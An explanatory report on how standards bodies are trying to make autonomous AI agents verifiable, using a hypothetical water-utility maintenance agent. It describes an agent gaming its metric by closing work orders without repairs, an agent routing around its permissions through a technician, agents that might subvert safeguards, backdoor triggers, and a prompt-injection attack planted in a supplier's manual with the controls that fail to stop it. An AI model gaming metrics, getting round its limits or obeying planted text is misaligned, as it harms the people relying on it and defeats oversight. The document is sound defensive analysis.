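# Verifying the behaviour and risks of autonomous AI agents through standards

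## AI agents, standards, and what verification means

An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model connected to software tools, that carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Agents write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and buy goods, sometimes for hours without human intervention. Anyone who buys, regulates or works alongside an agent needs grounds for judging what it will do and what it could damage. Standards bodies, which write agreed technical requirements, have started trying to provide those grounds. The US government's main programme on agent standards began only in February 2026, and much of its output so far consists of guidance, drafts and requests for comment.

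### Why an agent is harder to check than a chatbot

The working US definition of an agent system comes from *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public call for evidence issued that January by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. Such a system contains at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary program code that surrounds the model and gives it tools. A tool is any function the model can trigger, such as searching a database or sending an email, and the model has some discretion over which tools to use and when. Larger systems link several sub-agents. NIST asked for evidence only about systems whose actions make lasting changes outside the system itself, and it excluded chatbots and document-retrieval systems that do not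 act on their own.

A hypothetical water utility runs a maintenance agent that reads sensor data and suppliers' manuals and issues about 200 work orders a week on its own. The agent is allowed to propose pump settings but not to change them.

If the utility had bought a chatbot to answer questions about pumps, a tester could grade its answers to a few hundred questions, and an engineer would still read each answer before touching anything. The agent's work orders go straight to a crew. Their wording is a poor guide to the harm they may do, because even a fluent, well-formatted order can send people to isolate the wrong pump. The tester therefore has to check what happened in the work-order system and, eventually, at the pumping station.

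The damage the agent could do depends heavily on its permissions. The utility could enforce the ban on changing pump settings by instructing the agent in its prompt, or by giving it an account with no write access to the control system. An inspector can confirm the account restriction in a few minutes. To confirm that the model obeys the instruction, the inspector has to watch it in many situations, including ones where changing the settings looks like the obvious fix. NIST listed least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the access it needs for its job, among the practices that organisations already apply to agents.

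The agent can still get a person to do what its permissions prevent it from doing directly. The account restriction doesn't stop it from issuing a work order that tells a technician to throttle a pump by hand, and a technician who treats work orders as instructions will do it. Adding a human approval step helps only while the human has time to think. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, warns in *AI Standards for Global Impact* that systems of several agents can flood people with requests to intervene, until fatigue leads to rushed approvals and human oversight fails.

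Long tasks pose a separate difficulty. To produce one work order, the agent might read a vibration sensor, identify the pump model, find the right page of the manual, compare the maintenance history, check the stock of parts and write the order. If the job takes twenty steps, each correct 99% of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, the chance of a faultless order is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. About 36 of the week's 200 orders would then contain a mistake. Real agents may do better or worse than this. An agent may correct its own mistakes, but a pump number misread at the second step also spoils every later step. Grading each step separately is therefore a poor way to estimate how often whole tasks succeed.

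Some of those mistakes are easier to undo than others. The utility can cancel an order before the crew leaves the depot, but not after the crew has drained a main. NIST asked respondents how far anyone has put "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of agents' actions into practice, and asked separately about agents that deal with machinery, web services, people who are not their users, and other agents. Reversing a database entry is a very different engineering problem from reversing a change to physical equipment, so a claim that an agent's actions are reversible needs to specify which actions.

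The hardest difficulty in writing a standard is that an agent's behaviour depends on a combination of things. In its January request, NIST asked how security risks vary with the model's capability, the scaffolding, the tools, and how an organisation deploys, hosts and uses the system. At the water utility, the vendor may swap in a newer model, the IT department may add a tool for ordering spare parts, or a supplier may rewrite a manual. Any of these can change what the agent does, even though the name on the contract stays the same. A test result is evidence about the combination tested, and how far it applies to a different one is open to argument. The utility also did not train the model, so it depends on what the developer tells it. NIST asked what documentation from model developers would help companies further down the chain, and which disclosures might themselves create new weaknesses.

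NIST's request also distinguishes three sources of trouble that can look identical from outside. First, an attacker can plant text in material the agent reads, such as hidden instructions in a supplier's manual. This is one route to agent hijacking, in which an outsider's text or data causes an agent to act against its user's intentions. Second, someone can build a backdoor into the model, so that it misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears. Third, a model that nobody has tampered with can pursue the wrong objective, as when an agent that the utility judges by the number of closed work orders closes them without a repair. In all three cases the crew sees a pump that still leaks, but the evidence that would have given warning is different.

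### Verification, validation and the kinds of requirement

Verification means checking by evidence that a system meets stated requirements, while validation checks that it suits its intended use. The words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech, but many problems in standards work arise when a system meets its requirements and still doesn't suit its use.

Suppose the utility requires that the agent's account have no write access to pump controls, and an inspector confirms that it has none. The agent passes verification. But the utility's purpose was to have a qualified operator think about every change of settings, so if technicians are throttling pumps just to follow work orders, the agent fails validation. An agent can also do excellent maintenance work and fail verification because its logs lack a field that the standard requires.

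Verification is only as good as the requirement being checked, and many of the qualities people want from agents have not yet been written as requirements. A tester cannot verify that an agent is "reliable" until that is defined as something measurable, such as that, over an agreed set of tasks and with a named version of the model, fewer than one in a thousand of its work orders identified the wrong pump. Writing such a requirement means deciding which tasks count, how to recognise an error and how many errors are tolerable, and most of the judgement is in these decisions.

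Requirements also differ in what they apply to. Some apply to an organisation, such as a rule that the utility shall keep a list of its agents and name an owner for each. An auditor checks this by interviewing staff and reading records. Such a rule gets harder to follow as the number of agents grows, and ITU doubts that a company could keep registering every agent in one central inventory. It suggests that the platforms on which companies build agents should keep the inventory automatically, recording each agent's identifier, creator, owner, degree of autonomy and connected data sources. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages its AI, also applies to organisations.

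A requirement on a product applies to the agent itself. For example, the agent shall refuse to issue a work order for a pump that is missing from the asset register. Testers check this by trying to make the agent issue such an order. A requirement on a single action applies to one event. For example, work order 4,117 shall include the sensor reading that prompted it and a record of the authority under which the agent issued it. Someone can check this by reading the work order.

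Evidence about one of these levels is weak evidence about another. A well-run utility can deploy an erratic agent, and an agent that performs very well on average in testing can still issue one disastrous order. A buyer who is shown a certificate should check whether it covers the vendor's management procedures or the agent itself, since a genuine certificate for the procedures can leave the buyer knowing very little about the agent.

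### Standards, guidelines, frameworks and laws

A standard is an agreed document of requirements or methods. Its requirements normally use the word "shall", so that a checker can say whether each one is met. A guideline offers recommendations, usually with "should". A risk framework is more general than either and describes how to find, measure and manage risks. American organisations most often cite NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A law binds people whether or not they agreed to it.

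A standard is voluntary until a law or contract makes it binding. The water utility, for example, could make one binding by writing it into its purchase agreement. Under the European Union's AI Act, harmonised standards remain voluntary, but a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's official journal. A company that takes another route has to show for itself that it complies.

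Calling a document a standard is an unreliable guide to how binding it is. Li (2026), in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*, reported the release in June of seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and call outside tools. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, 科技日报 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, counted eight documents and reported that they are formally classed as guiding technical documents, which puts them closer to guidelines. It also reported that three government bodies had called in May for stronger implementation of standards on agent interconnection, so a government can push companies to adopt a document even if it is formally advisory.

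### Who writes the documents

| Body | What it is | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | US government agency; it does not regulate AI companies | Risk frameworks, voluntary guidelines, catalogues of security controls, test methods |
| ISO/IEC | Two worldwide bodies with national members, working on AI through a joint committee | International standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 |
| CEN-CENELEC | Two European bodies whose members are national standards organisations | European standards, including those meant to support the AI Act |
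| ETSI | European body for telecommunications and digital technology, which companies can join directly | Technical specifications and standards, including work on securing AI |
| IEEE | International professional association of engineers | Engineering standards, including one on the transparency of autonomous systems |
| ITU | United Nations agency | Recommendations and reports on telecommunications and, increasingly, AI |
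| Industry consortia | Groups of companies and other organisations | Shared protocols and working-group guidance |
| Private schemes | Auditors, insurers and specialist firms | Their own requirements, audits and certificates |

These bodies differ as much in speed as in membership. An ISO standard often takes about three years from proposal to publication because national committees have to comment and vote. A vendor may replace the model inside an agent several times in that time. Consortia move faster, and they produce much of the technical infrastructure, such as the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data. ITU regards protocols of this kind as central to governing agents but holds that they still need guidance from institutions and policymakers. Some consortium work also covers governance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI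 risk, says in its *NIST RFI Response* that it belongs to industry working groups on agent governance at the Agentic AI Foundation and the World Economic Forum.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

Within NIST, most of the work on agents falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a notice from ANSI, which coordinates private standards-making in the United States, describes CAISI as the government's main point of contact for companies on testing and joint research into commercial AI systems.

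CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. In NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the stated worry is commercial as well as technical: without confidence that agents are reliable and can work with one another, adoption will stall and the market will fragment. The announcement also names US dominance in the technology as a goal. The Initiative has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) spells out:

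- *Industry-led standards.* NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for industry to build on, while the government works to keep a leading role in international bodies.
- *Community-led protocols.* NIST looks for barriers to protocols that let agents from different makers work together, and the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects in the area.
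- *Research.* NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security evaluations.

These pillars are not equally useful to the water utility. Much of the first two concerns interoperability, but an agent can follow every protocol correctly and still order the wrong repair. The third is the most relevant to a buyer, because NIST intends its security evaluations partly for "consumer comparison", or helping people choose between products.

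The Initiative began by gathering opinions. NIST made the January request for information part of it, with comments due on 9 March, and its Information Technology Laboratory took comments until 2 April on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation. CAISI planned to hold listening sessions from April on what was holding back the adoption of AI, particularly agents, in specific sectors.

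In May, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which covers the January request. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. They also largely agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted government to give practical guidance on implementation, help with sharing information, and promote standards. People choose whether to answer such requests, and many respondents sell agents or security products, so the agreement is better evidence of what the industry wants than of how large the threats are. Fisher (2026) followed on 27 August with *Back to the Future*, a post on why agents need a sound identity system.

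In an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (AI) with "super intelligence" (SI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that the instruction covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but not statutory documents, and that the order defines the new term by reference to the existing legal definition of AI. The order changes wording and makes no finding that today's systems surpass human beings, which is what researchers usually mean by "superintelligence". It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

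CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some older names remain in use alongside the new ones. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency edited the day after the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original title. The definition of an agent hardly changed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI agent" in almost the same words that the January request used for an "AI agent system". Anyone searching federal documents for rules on agents now has to search for both "AI" and "SI" agents.

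Those *Key Practices*, which CAISSI wrote in October with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, are ten voluntary practices for preparing for and handling incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also suit companies that deploy them. The second post in the identity series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. On 9 November NIST released a draft catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), presents its terminology as a common language for future standards. NIST (2026) described it as focused on attacks on agents and invited comments until 18 December. NIST announced the draft as a cybersecurity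 publication and did not tie it to the Initiative.

These documents are groundwork, but none is a standard in the sense of an agreed set of requirements that an inspector could use to pass or fail the utility's agent. Some of this groundwork is necessary, because two laboratories cannot compare results on hijacking until they define the term the same way. But a utility that wants to deploy an agent now has to assemble its case from parts that different bodies wrote for different purposes.

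### The chain of evidence

The case starts with a risk framework, which gives the utility a procedure for identifying what could go wrong and turning those concerns into requirements that can be checked. The results go into a risk profile, which describes this particular agent's abilities, permissions, possible harms, safeguards and remaining risk. Tests then show how the agent behaves, both on ordinary maintenance jobs and when someone is trying to hijack it. Once the agent is in use, records of its actions link each order to the agent that issued it and the authority it had. Both these records and the pumps are monitored for behaviour that the tests did not predict. Finally, an outside assessor, who has less stake in a favourable result than the vendor or the utility, examines the evidence.

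A gap early in the chain tends to carry through to the later steps. If the risk profile omits the possibility that a work order could lead a technician to change a pump setting, the testers have no reason to test for it, the logs may not mark such orders, and an assessor who checks the agent against its profile will find no problems.

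## How a risk framework becomes a checkable requirement

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), or AI RMF, is voluntary and not specific to any sector, so a bank and a water utility can both use it. It divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

Under Govern, the utility decides who is responsible for its maintenance agent and how much risk it will accept. Under Map, it works out what the agent is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it assesses those risks through testing and other methods. Under Manage, it decides which risks to reduce, avoid or accept, and acts on those decisions. Govern applies to the whole organisation all the time, while the utility can work through the other three separately for each AI system.

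NIST splits each function into categories and subcategories, and most subcategories describe an outcome. The outcome in Measure 2.7, for instance, is that the organisation has evaluated and documented the system's security and resilience. The utility could achieve this by spending two weeks trying to hijack the agent, or by writing a two-page memo about its firewall. An inspector could confirm that an evaluation exists, but the subcategory gives little basis for calling the memo inadequate. NIST left the framework loose deliberately. According to its *AI RMF Core* (2023), the actions under each function are not a checklist, and organisations need not take them in order.

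NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but none of these deletions concerns agents.

### What the framework leaves open for agents

The AI RMF does not define agents separately. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on agents and the law, points out that they fall under the framework's general definition of an AI system, which allows for any degree of autonomy. The utility therefore applies the same four functions to its agent as it would to a program that only forecasts pump failures, and has to work out for itself what difference the agent's freedom to act makes.

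*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that a framework for agents needs explicit, enforceable limits on autonomy. It also calls for assessing the whole course of an agent's work, including how it plans, which tools it picks and what it changes. At the utility, reading a manual, opening a work order and requesting a crew can each look normal even when the sequence ends with the crew shutting down a healthy pump.

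The most detailed attempt to extend the AI RMF to agents is the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which Madkour, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published in February 2026. A profile adapts a framework to one sector or technology, and this one keeps the AI RMF's four functions. *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, describes what the researchers added to each function.

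Under Govern, they define six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a human is in direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at L4 and L5 need extra safeguards, including emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions tied to roles. The scale is hard to apply to an agent that has more autonomy in some actions than in others. The utility's agent issues work orders without approval, which puts it near the top of the scale, but it can only propose pump settings, which puts it near the bottom. A single level for the whole agent would hide this difference, so the utility would do better to assign a level to each kind of action.

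Under Map, the Berkeley researchers add risks that arise when agents work together or escape supervision. For example, one agent's error can become another agent's input, and an agent can act faster than its monitors can respond. Under Measure, they recommend testing agents in degraded conditions, such as partial system failures and tight deadlines, and comparing the results with human performance on similar tasks. They also recommend assessing security in two steps, starting with the protections outside the model, which behave the same way every time, and then assessing how well the model itself resists malicious text. The utility would therefore check the agent's account permissions before checking whether the model obeys its prompt.

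Under Manage, they recommend least privilege, human review of high-risk actions and several ways of shutting an agent down. When nobody can see an agent's reasoning well enough, they would treat the agent as untrusted and contain it from outside. They assume only that such an agent might be able to subvert its safeguards, not that it has bad intentions.

*Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a Stanford Law School commentary, calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind but finds its safeguards much weaker than its risk analysis. Some of the profile's human checkpoints depend on a count, such as calls to outside software or minutes run unsupervised. If the utility set a checkpoint at every fiftieth call, the agent could issue a false work order on its twelfth, before any human review. The commentary also notes that stopping an agent does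 not stop sub-agents to which it has already handed work. It favours gates that block a risky action until a human approves it.

The point about sub-agents is good, but the contrast between checkpoints and gates is exaggerated. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley researchers also recommend checking an agent's plans before it executes them and requiring approval before it communicates with outsiders. The commentary's alternative comes from a catalogue of 48 controls that the commentary's author promotes. It requires human approval for specified actions above defined risk thresholds, but someone still has to specify the actions and define the thresholds. An inspector at the utility could not use either document as it stands to pass or fail the agent.

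### From outcomes to controls

NIST's documents use several layers to get from an outcome to something an inspector can check. Profiles are the layer below the framework. NIST published one for generative AI in July 2024 and, according to the overview page of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, released a concept note in April 2026 for another on critical infrastructure.

The Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596) adapts a different framework, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, whose six functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025), covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and withstanding attacks that use AI. The utility's concern about its agent belongs mainly to the first area. The draft helps an organisation prioritise cybersecurity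 outcomes but leaves the choice of specific safeguards to the layers below.

Those safeguards are listed in NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand controls and enhancements. Each has a code, a statement of what the organisation or system must do, and a discussion of how to apply it. Federal agencies must use the catalogue, while a utility can adopt it by choice or by contract. Many of the controls contain blanks, which NIST calls organisation-defined parameters. For example, the control on input validation, SI-10, requires a system to check that certain inputs are valid but leaves the organisation to name them. The utility has to name those inputs before an assessor has anything definite to check.

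A control overlay fills in such blanks for one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and set the missing values. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) describes how NIST plans to write overlays for AI. The team picks a use case, assesses its cybersecurity risks, and chooses and tailors controls for them. It then compares those controls with the ones an organisation already has to find gaps. One reason for the project, according to Pillitteri and Vassilev, is that existing guidelines are often very high-level and organisations need guidance that people can assess consistently.

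The last layer is the assessment procedure. SP 800-53A, the companion to the catalogue, gives assessors three methods:

- *Examine* means reading, inspecting or observing something, such as a policy, a configuration file or a log.
- *Interview* means questioning the people who run or rely on the control.
- *Test* means operating the control under set conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen.

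The three methods can give conflicting results. The utility's access policy may say that the agent cannot change pump settings, and the administrator may believe it, but a tester who logs in with the agent's account may still be able to change one. For each point checked, the assessor records a finding of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".

### One risk traced through the layers

Suppose somebody adds a sentence to a supplier's manual saying that pumps of a certain model need new seals every two weeks. The agent reads the manual and issues forty work orders, and crews begin isolating pumps that have nothing wrong with them.

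Under the AI RMF, the utility would identify this risk and its dependence on outside documents in the Map function. Following the Berkeley profile, it would test the agent's resistance to malicious text and limit what the agent can do if that resistance fails. The Cyber AI Profile would place the problem among the risks of securing AI systems. None of the three documents contains a requirement that an inspector could check, so the utility needs the catalogue. Three controls look relevant: AC-6 on least privilege, SI-10 on input validation, and AU-10 on non-repudiation, which means keeping evidence strong enough that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it.

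The requirements in the following table are invented for illustration. NIST has published no list of controls for this risk, and another engineer could defend a different selection.

| Control | Requirement the utility might write | Examine | Interview | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | The agent's account can create work orders for one maintenance district and cannot write to pump controls | The account's permissions | The administrator who grants access | Log in as the agent and try to change a pump setting |
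| SI-10, input validation | The work-order system rejects a repair order from the agent unless the pump is in the asset register and a recent sensor reading supports the repair | The validation rules and the log of rejected orders | The engineer who chose the rules | Submit orders with wrong pump numbers and missing readings |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Every order carries a digital signature tied to the agent's own identity and names the version of the manual it used | A sample of signed orders | The staff who manage the signing keys | Alter a signed order and see whether the signature check fails |

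Assessors know how to collect the kind of evidence in the table, but the agent could pass every check and still be vulnerable to the attack.

AC-6 cannot prevent the false orders, because issuing work orders is the agent's job. It can only confine the damage to one district and keep the agent away from the pump controls. AU-10 doesn't prevent them either, because the agent did issue each false order and the signature would be valid. The record of manual versions would help afterwards, when the utility needs to find all forty orders and cancel those that crews have not yet carried out.

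SI-10 comes closest to stopping the attack, but its effectiveness depends largely on which input the utility checks. The obvious choice is the manual. In a draft that discusses a related control, NIST (2026) suggests screening incoming data for system commands, as programmers screen web forms for database commands. This works when commands have a recognisable form, but the sentence about seals contains no command and reads like any other sentence in a maintenance manual. The utility could accept manuals only from approved suppliers, which would keep out a stranger's forgery but not a file someone altered on the supplier's own website.

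Checking the work order is more promising, because a program can compare its fields with other records. The rule in the table would block an order for an invented breakdown. But the rule covers only repairs, so it would let through the seal replacements, which look like routine maintenance and so would not be expected to follow an alarming sensor reading. The utility would need another rule, such as requiring an engineer to approve any change to a service interval. It is unlikely to think of that rule until someone has worked through this particular attack, because it would not find the rule by reading the catalogue more carefully.

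SP 800-53A allows two findings, satisfied or other than satisfied. These suit a permission that is either present or absent, but they are harder to apply to a language model, which may ignore the false sentence in 47 of 50 altered manuals and act on it in the other three. Before an assessor can choose a finding, the utility has to say how many manuals the tester should alter and how many failures it will accept. SP 800-53A lets assessors vary the depth and breadth of their assessment, but it sets neither number. Experiments on agent hijacking can help the utility choose both.

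### NIST's unfinished overlays for agents

A published overlay for agents would spare the utility some of this work. NIST (2025) announced a project to write overlays for AI systems on 14 August 2025, under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. On 20 October 2026 the agency renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS, to comply with the president's order on terminology. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page, lists five use cases:

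- adapting and using generative systems, such as a chat assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive systems
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for developers

The utility's agent falls under the third. NIST's January 2026 draft outline puts both agent use cases in one volume, IR 8605D, which is scheduled for release last. An overview, IR 8605, and the volume on predictive systems, IR 8605A, come first. NIST planned to issue drafts of those two by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. As of its 20 October update, the project page still offered only one overlay text, the January outline for predictive systems.

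That outline still helps the utility because one of its two examples is predictive maintenance, in which a model analyses sensor data, forecasts failures and automates work orders. The utility's agent does much the same job. The main difference is that the agent also reads manuals and decides what to do about them, and the attack exploits this ability.

The outline also suggests how firm the finished overlays will be. For each of eleven sample controls, NIST shows whether it would adapt the requirement itself, the blanks or the discussion. It doesn't change any of the requirements. For the control on vulnerability scanning, it suggests a value for a blank, so that organisations would scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at regular intervals. For the other ten, it adds only discussion. The entry for least privilege names AI agents among the machine identities that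 the control covers. It also recommends that organisations "consider assigning unique, non-shared identities" to parts of the system, but an assessor cannot fail a utility for considering this and deciding against it.

The samples are incomplete, and NIST may be stricter with agents. Its longer list of candidate controls for predictive systems includes SI-10 and several on logging, but not AU-10. The outline assumes that an organisation already has NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems in place, but those don't include AU-10 either, because NIST reserves it for high-impact systems. A utility that waited for the overlay and followed its assumptions might never consider AU-10, which ties each work order to the agent that issued it.

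NIST builds the overlays partly by matching controls to the attacks listed in its own machine learning catalogue. The November draft of that catalogue added a separate index of attacks on agents, so the people writing the agent volume will have a list to work from, though the wording of that index may still change.

### Why a management-system standard checks something else

ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in December 2023, has requirements worded with "shall", and an outside auditor can certify an organisation against them. This makes it much firmer in form than the AI RMF.

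An auditor at the utility would look for a process for assessing AI risks, records showing that staff had followed it, an assessment of how the agent could affect people, internal audits, and regular reviews by senior management. The standard also lists reference controls, including one under which the organisation defines how it will verify and validate its AI systems and chooses its own criteria for doing so.

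If the utility had never considered that somebody might alter a manual, a good auditor might notice that its risk assessment ignored outside documents. But if the utility had considered the risk, recorded it as unlikely and had a manager accept it, the auditor could find everything in order. In either case, the auditor would not need to test the agent with an altered manual.

The certificate still has some value because a utility with a working management system is more likely to notice the false orders, know who can stop the agent, and change its controls afterwards. The planned NIST overlays come closest to covering the agent's conduct, but they are voluntary guidance. For now, the firmest requirements apply to the organisation rather than the agent.

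### The case against flexible frameworks, and for them

In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) argue that frameworks, laws and lists of risks for AI specify what to verify but not how. They contrast this with DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, which sorts software into five levels and sets the testing each level needs. No comparable standard exists for agents in business.

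They propose generating tests automatically from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and measures. Each rule yields at least two test scenarios, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. A rule with a numerical limit, such as a duty to report cash transactions above $10,000, also yields scenarios just above and just below the limit. A water utility could do the same with its own rules. If a rule forbids crews from isolating both pumps at a station, a program could generate a case in which one pump is already out of service and the manual calls for work on the other.

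Tuan and Sanyal tried this in finance, insurance and healthcare, generating 1,800 scenarios and checking them against 125 regulatory requirements. Tests from the ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, against 33.1% for a common method based on imagining different kinds of user and what each might ask. But the ontology's advantage over asking a language model to write tests was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. More than half of the requirements still had no test. Coverage also measures only which requirements the tests address, so even high coverage would not show that an agent that passed the tests was safe to use.

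The best evidence for flexibility comes from the same paper. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, where its decisions had no effect, to screen new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent handled 27 cases correctly and missed two matches because a badly configured rule stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. An international committee would not have written a test for that, because it required knowing how the bank converted names from one spelling to another, just as testing the utility's agent requires knowing that routine maintenance orders are not triggered by sensor alarms. A fixed national test for maintenance agents would probably miss both faults, and vendors would soon tune their products to pass it.

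NIST has mostly favoured flexibility. Organisations can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions in its overlays as they like. In August 2026, NIST also issued a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it is a four-stage method for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives. NIST would thus standardise how organisations design a test and let them decide its content.

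This division of labour is sensible for the content but works less well for the pass mark. In its January outline, NIST expects organisations to deploy a model only if it meets "organization-defined quality metrics". A utility that has bought its agent and just seen it act on three altered manuals out of 50 has a strong incentive to define 10% as an acceptable failure rate. Bank examiners can challenge such a choice. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use these systems, with illustrative controls and tiers of risk. A utility that adopts the AI RMF voluntarily has no examiner unless a law or contract provides one. It can still make its pass mark harder to change to suit the results by recording it before testing starts and showing it to whoever will rely on them.

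## Documenting an agent's risk profile

The utility can use a risk profile to record its pass mark before testing starts, along with the facts the pass mark depends on. Unlike a framework profile, such as NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a risk profile describes one agent deployed in one place.

### What goes into a profile

The first entry defines what the profile covers. The utility lists the current versions of the agent's model, prompt, program code and tools, identifies the agent's account and names an owner. The utility also records where the agent ends and other systems begin, because this can affect test results. If the work-order system checks orders before crews see them, a tester who bypasses that check will get different results from one who doesn't.

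The profile should then describe the agent's purpose, its data and tools, its permissions, and how much it does without asking for approval. The description of purpose should include exclusions as well as aims. For example, someone will eventually ask a pump-maintenance agent about chlorine dosing, so the utility should decide in advance whether the agent may answer.

The utility uses these entries to identify possible harms, then estimates how likely and how severe each one is, lists the safeguards against it and records what tests have shown. Some risk will remain, and a named person has to accept it or restrict the agent further. The last entry lists the changes that would make the profile out of date.

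The most detailed published template comes from finance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) proposes a standard profile for every agent that a bank deploys. The paper is a September working draft, written largely within MLCommons, a non-profit consortium known for benchmarks of AI hardware. Hsu was previously acting head of the OCC, the US bank supervisor. One of the paper's best ideas is to label each important entry by whether it was measured, checked against the running configuration, taken from a signed document or personally attested. Entries that nobody has supplied are labelled "absent".

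The following profile for the utility's agent is invented, but it uses those labels.

| Entry | What the utility records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| System and versions | Maintenance agent 3.2, with the model version, prompt and four tools in use on 1 December 2026. Owner: head of maintenance | Configuration |
| Purpose | Plan inspections and repairs of pumps in the north district. Excludes emergencies and water treatment | Signed document |
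| Data and tools | Reads sensor data, maintenance history, stock lists and suppliers' manuals. Writes to the work-order system | Configuration |
| Permissions | Can create work orders for one district. Cannot write to pump controls | Measured: a tester logged in as the agent and tried |
| Autonomy | Issues about 200 work orders a week, nearly all without approval. Proposes pump settings, which an operator accepts or rejects | Configuration. Nobody has checked how carefully operators review the proposals |
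| Harm 1 | A false sentence in a manual causes needless seal replacements. Severity: moderate. Likelihood: the agent acts on about 6% of altered manuals, but nobody knows how often manuals are altered | Partly measured |
| Harm 2 | A work order tells a technician to throttle a pump by hand. Severity: high. Likelihood: unknown | Absent |
| Safeguards | The work-order system rejects repairs that no recent sensor reading supports. An engineer approves changes to service intervals. The duty manager can halt all the agent's orders | First two measured, third attested by the owner |
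| Test evidence | 50 altered manuals. Pass mark, set in advance: at most one failure. Result: three failures, after which the utility added the engineer's approval | Measured |
| Remaining risk | Engineers may approve false intervals out of habit. The operations director accepts this until March. She does not accept Harm 2, so an operator must approve any order that mentions a pump setting | Signed document |
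| Changes that force a new version | A new model, prompt or tool, wider permissions, another district, or the loss of a safeguard | Signed document |

The gaps are among the most useful entries in the profile. It records that nobody has tested for Harm 2, which gave the operations director a reason to restrict the agent. The likelihood of Harm 1 depends on more than the precise-looking figure of 6%. It also depends on how often somebody alters a manual, which no test of the agent can measure.

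### Describing autonomy and actions in the same words

Two utilities could each fill in this table honestly and still be unable to compare their agents, because one might call "supervised" what the other calls "autonomous". Hsu and colleagues therefore standardise four parts of the description: how much the agent does alone, where it works, what it may do, and what contains it. For the first part they use five tiers, adapted mainly from the scale for self-driving cars:

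- *T0:* the agent only reads or suggests, and a person does the work.
- *T1:* the agent helps with single actions, and a person starts each one.
- *T2:* the agent carries out a task of several steps, and a person approves every important action.
- *T3:* the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.
- *T4:* the agent acts without approval at the time. Software blocks actions outside its limits, and the system has to reach a tested safe state if something fails.

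There is also a label, U, for agents whose limits or fallback nobody has specified. When issuing work orders, the utility's agent is at T3 if it passes difficult cases to a planner. It is at U if nobody has decided what it should do when the sensor feed fails, in which case the utility should fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

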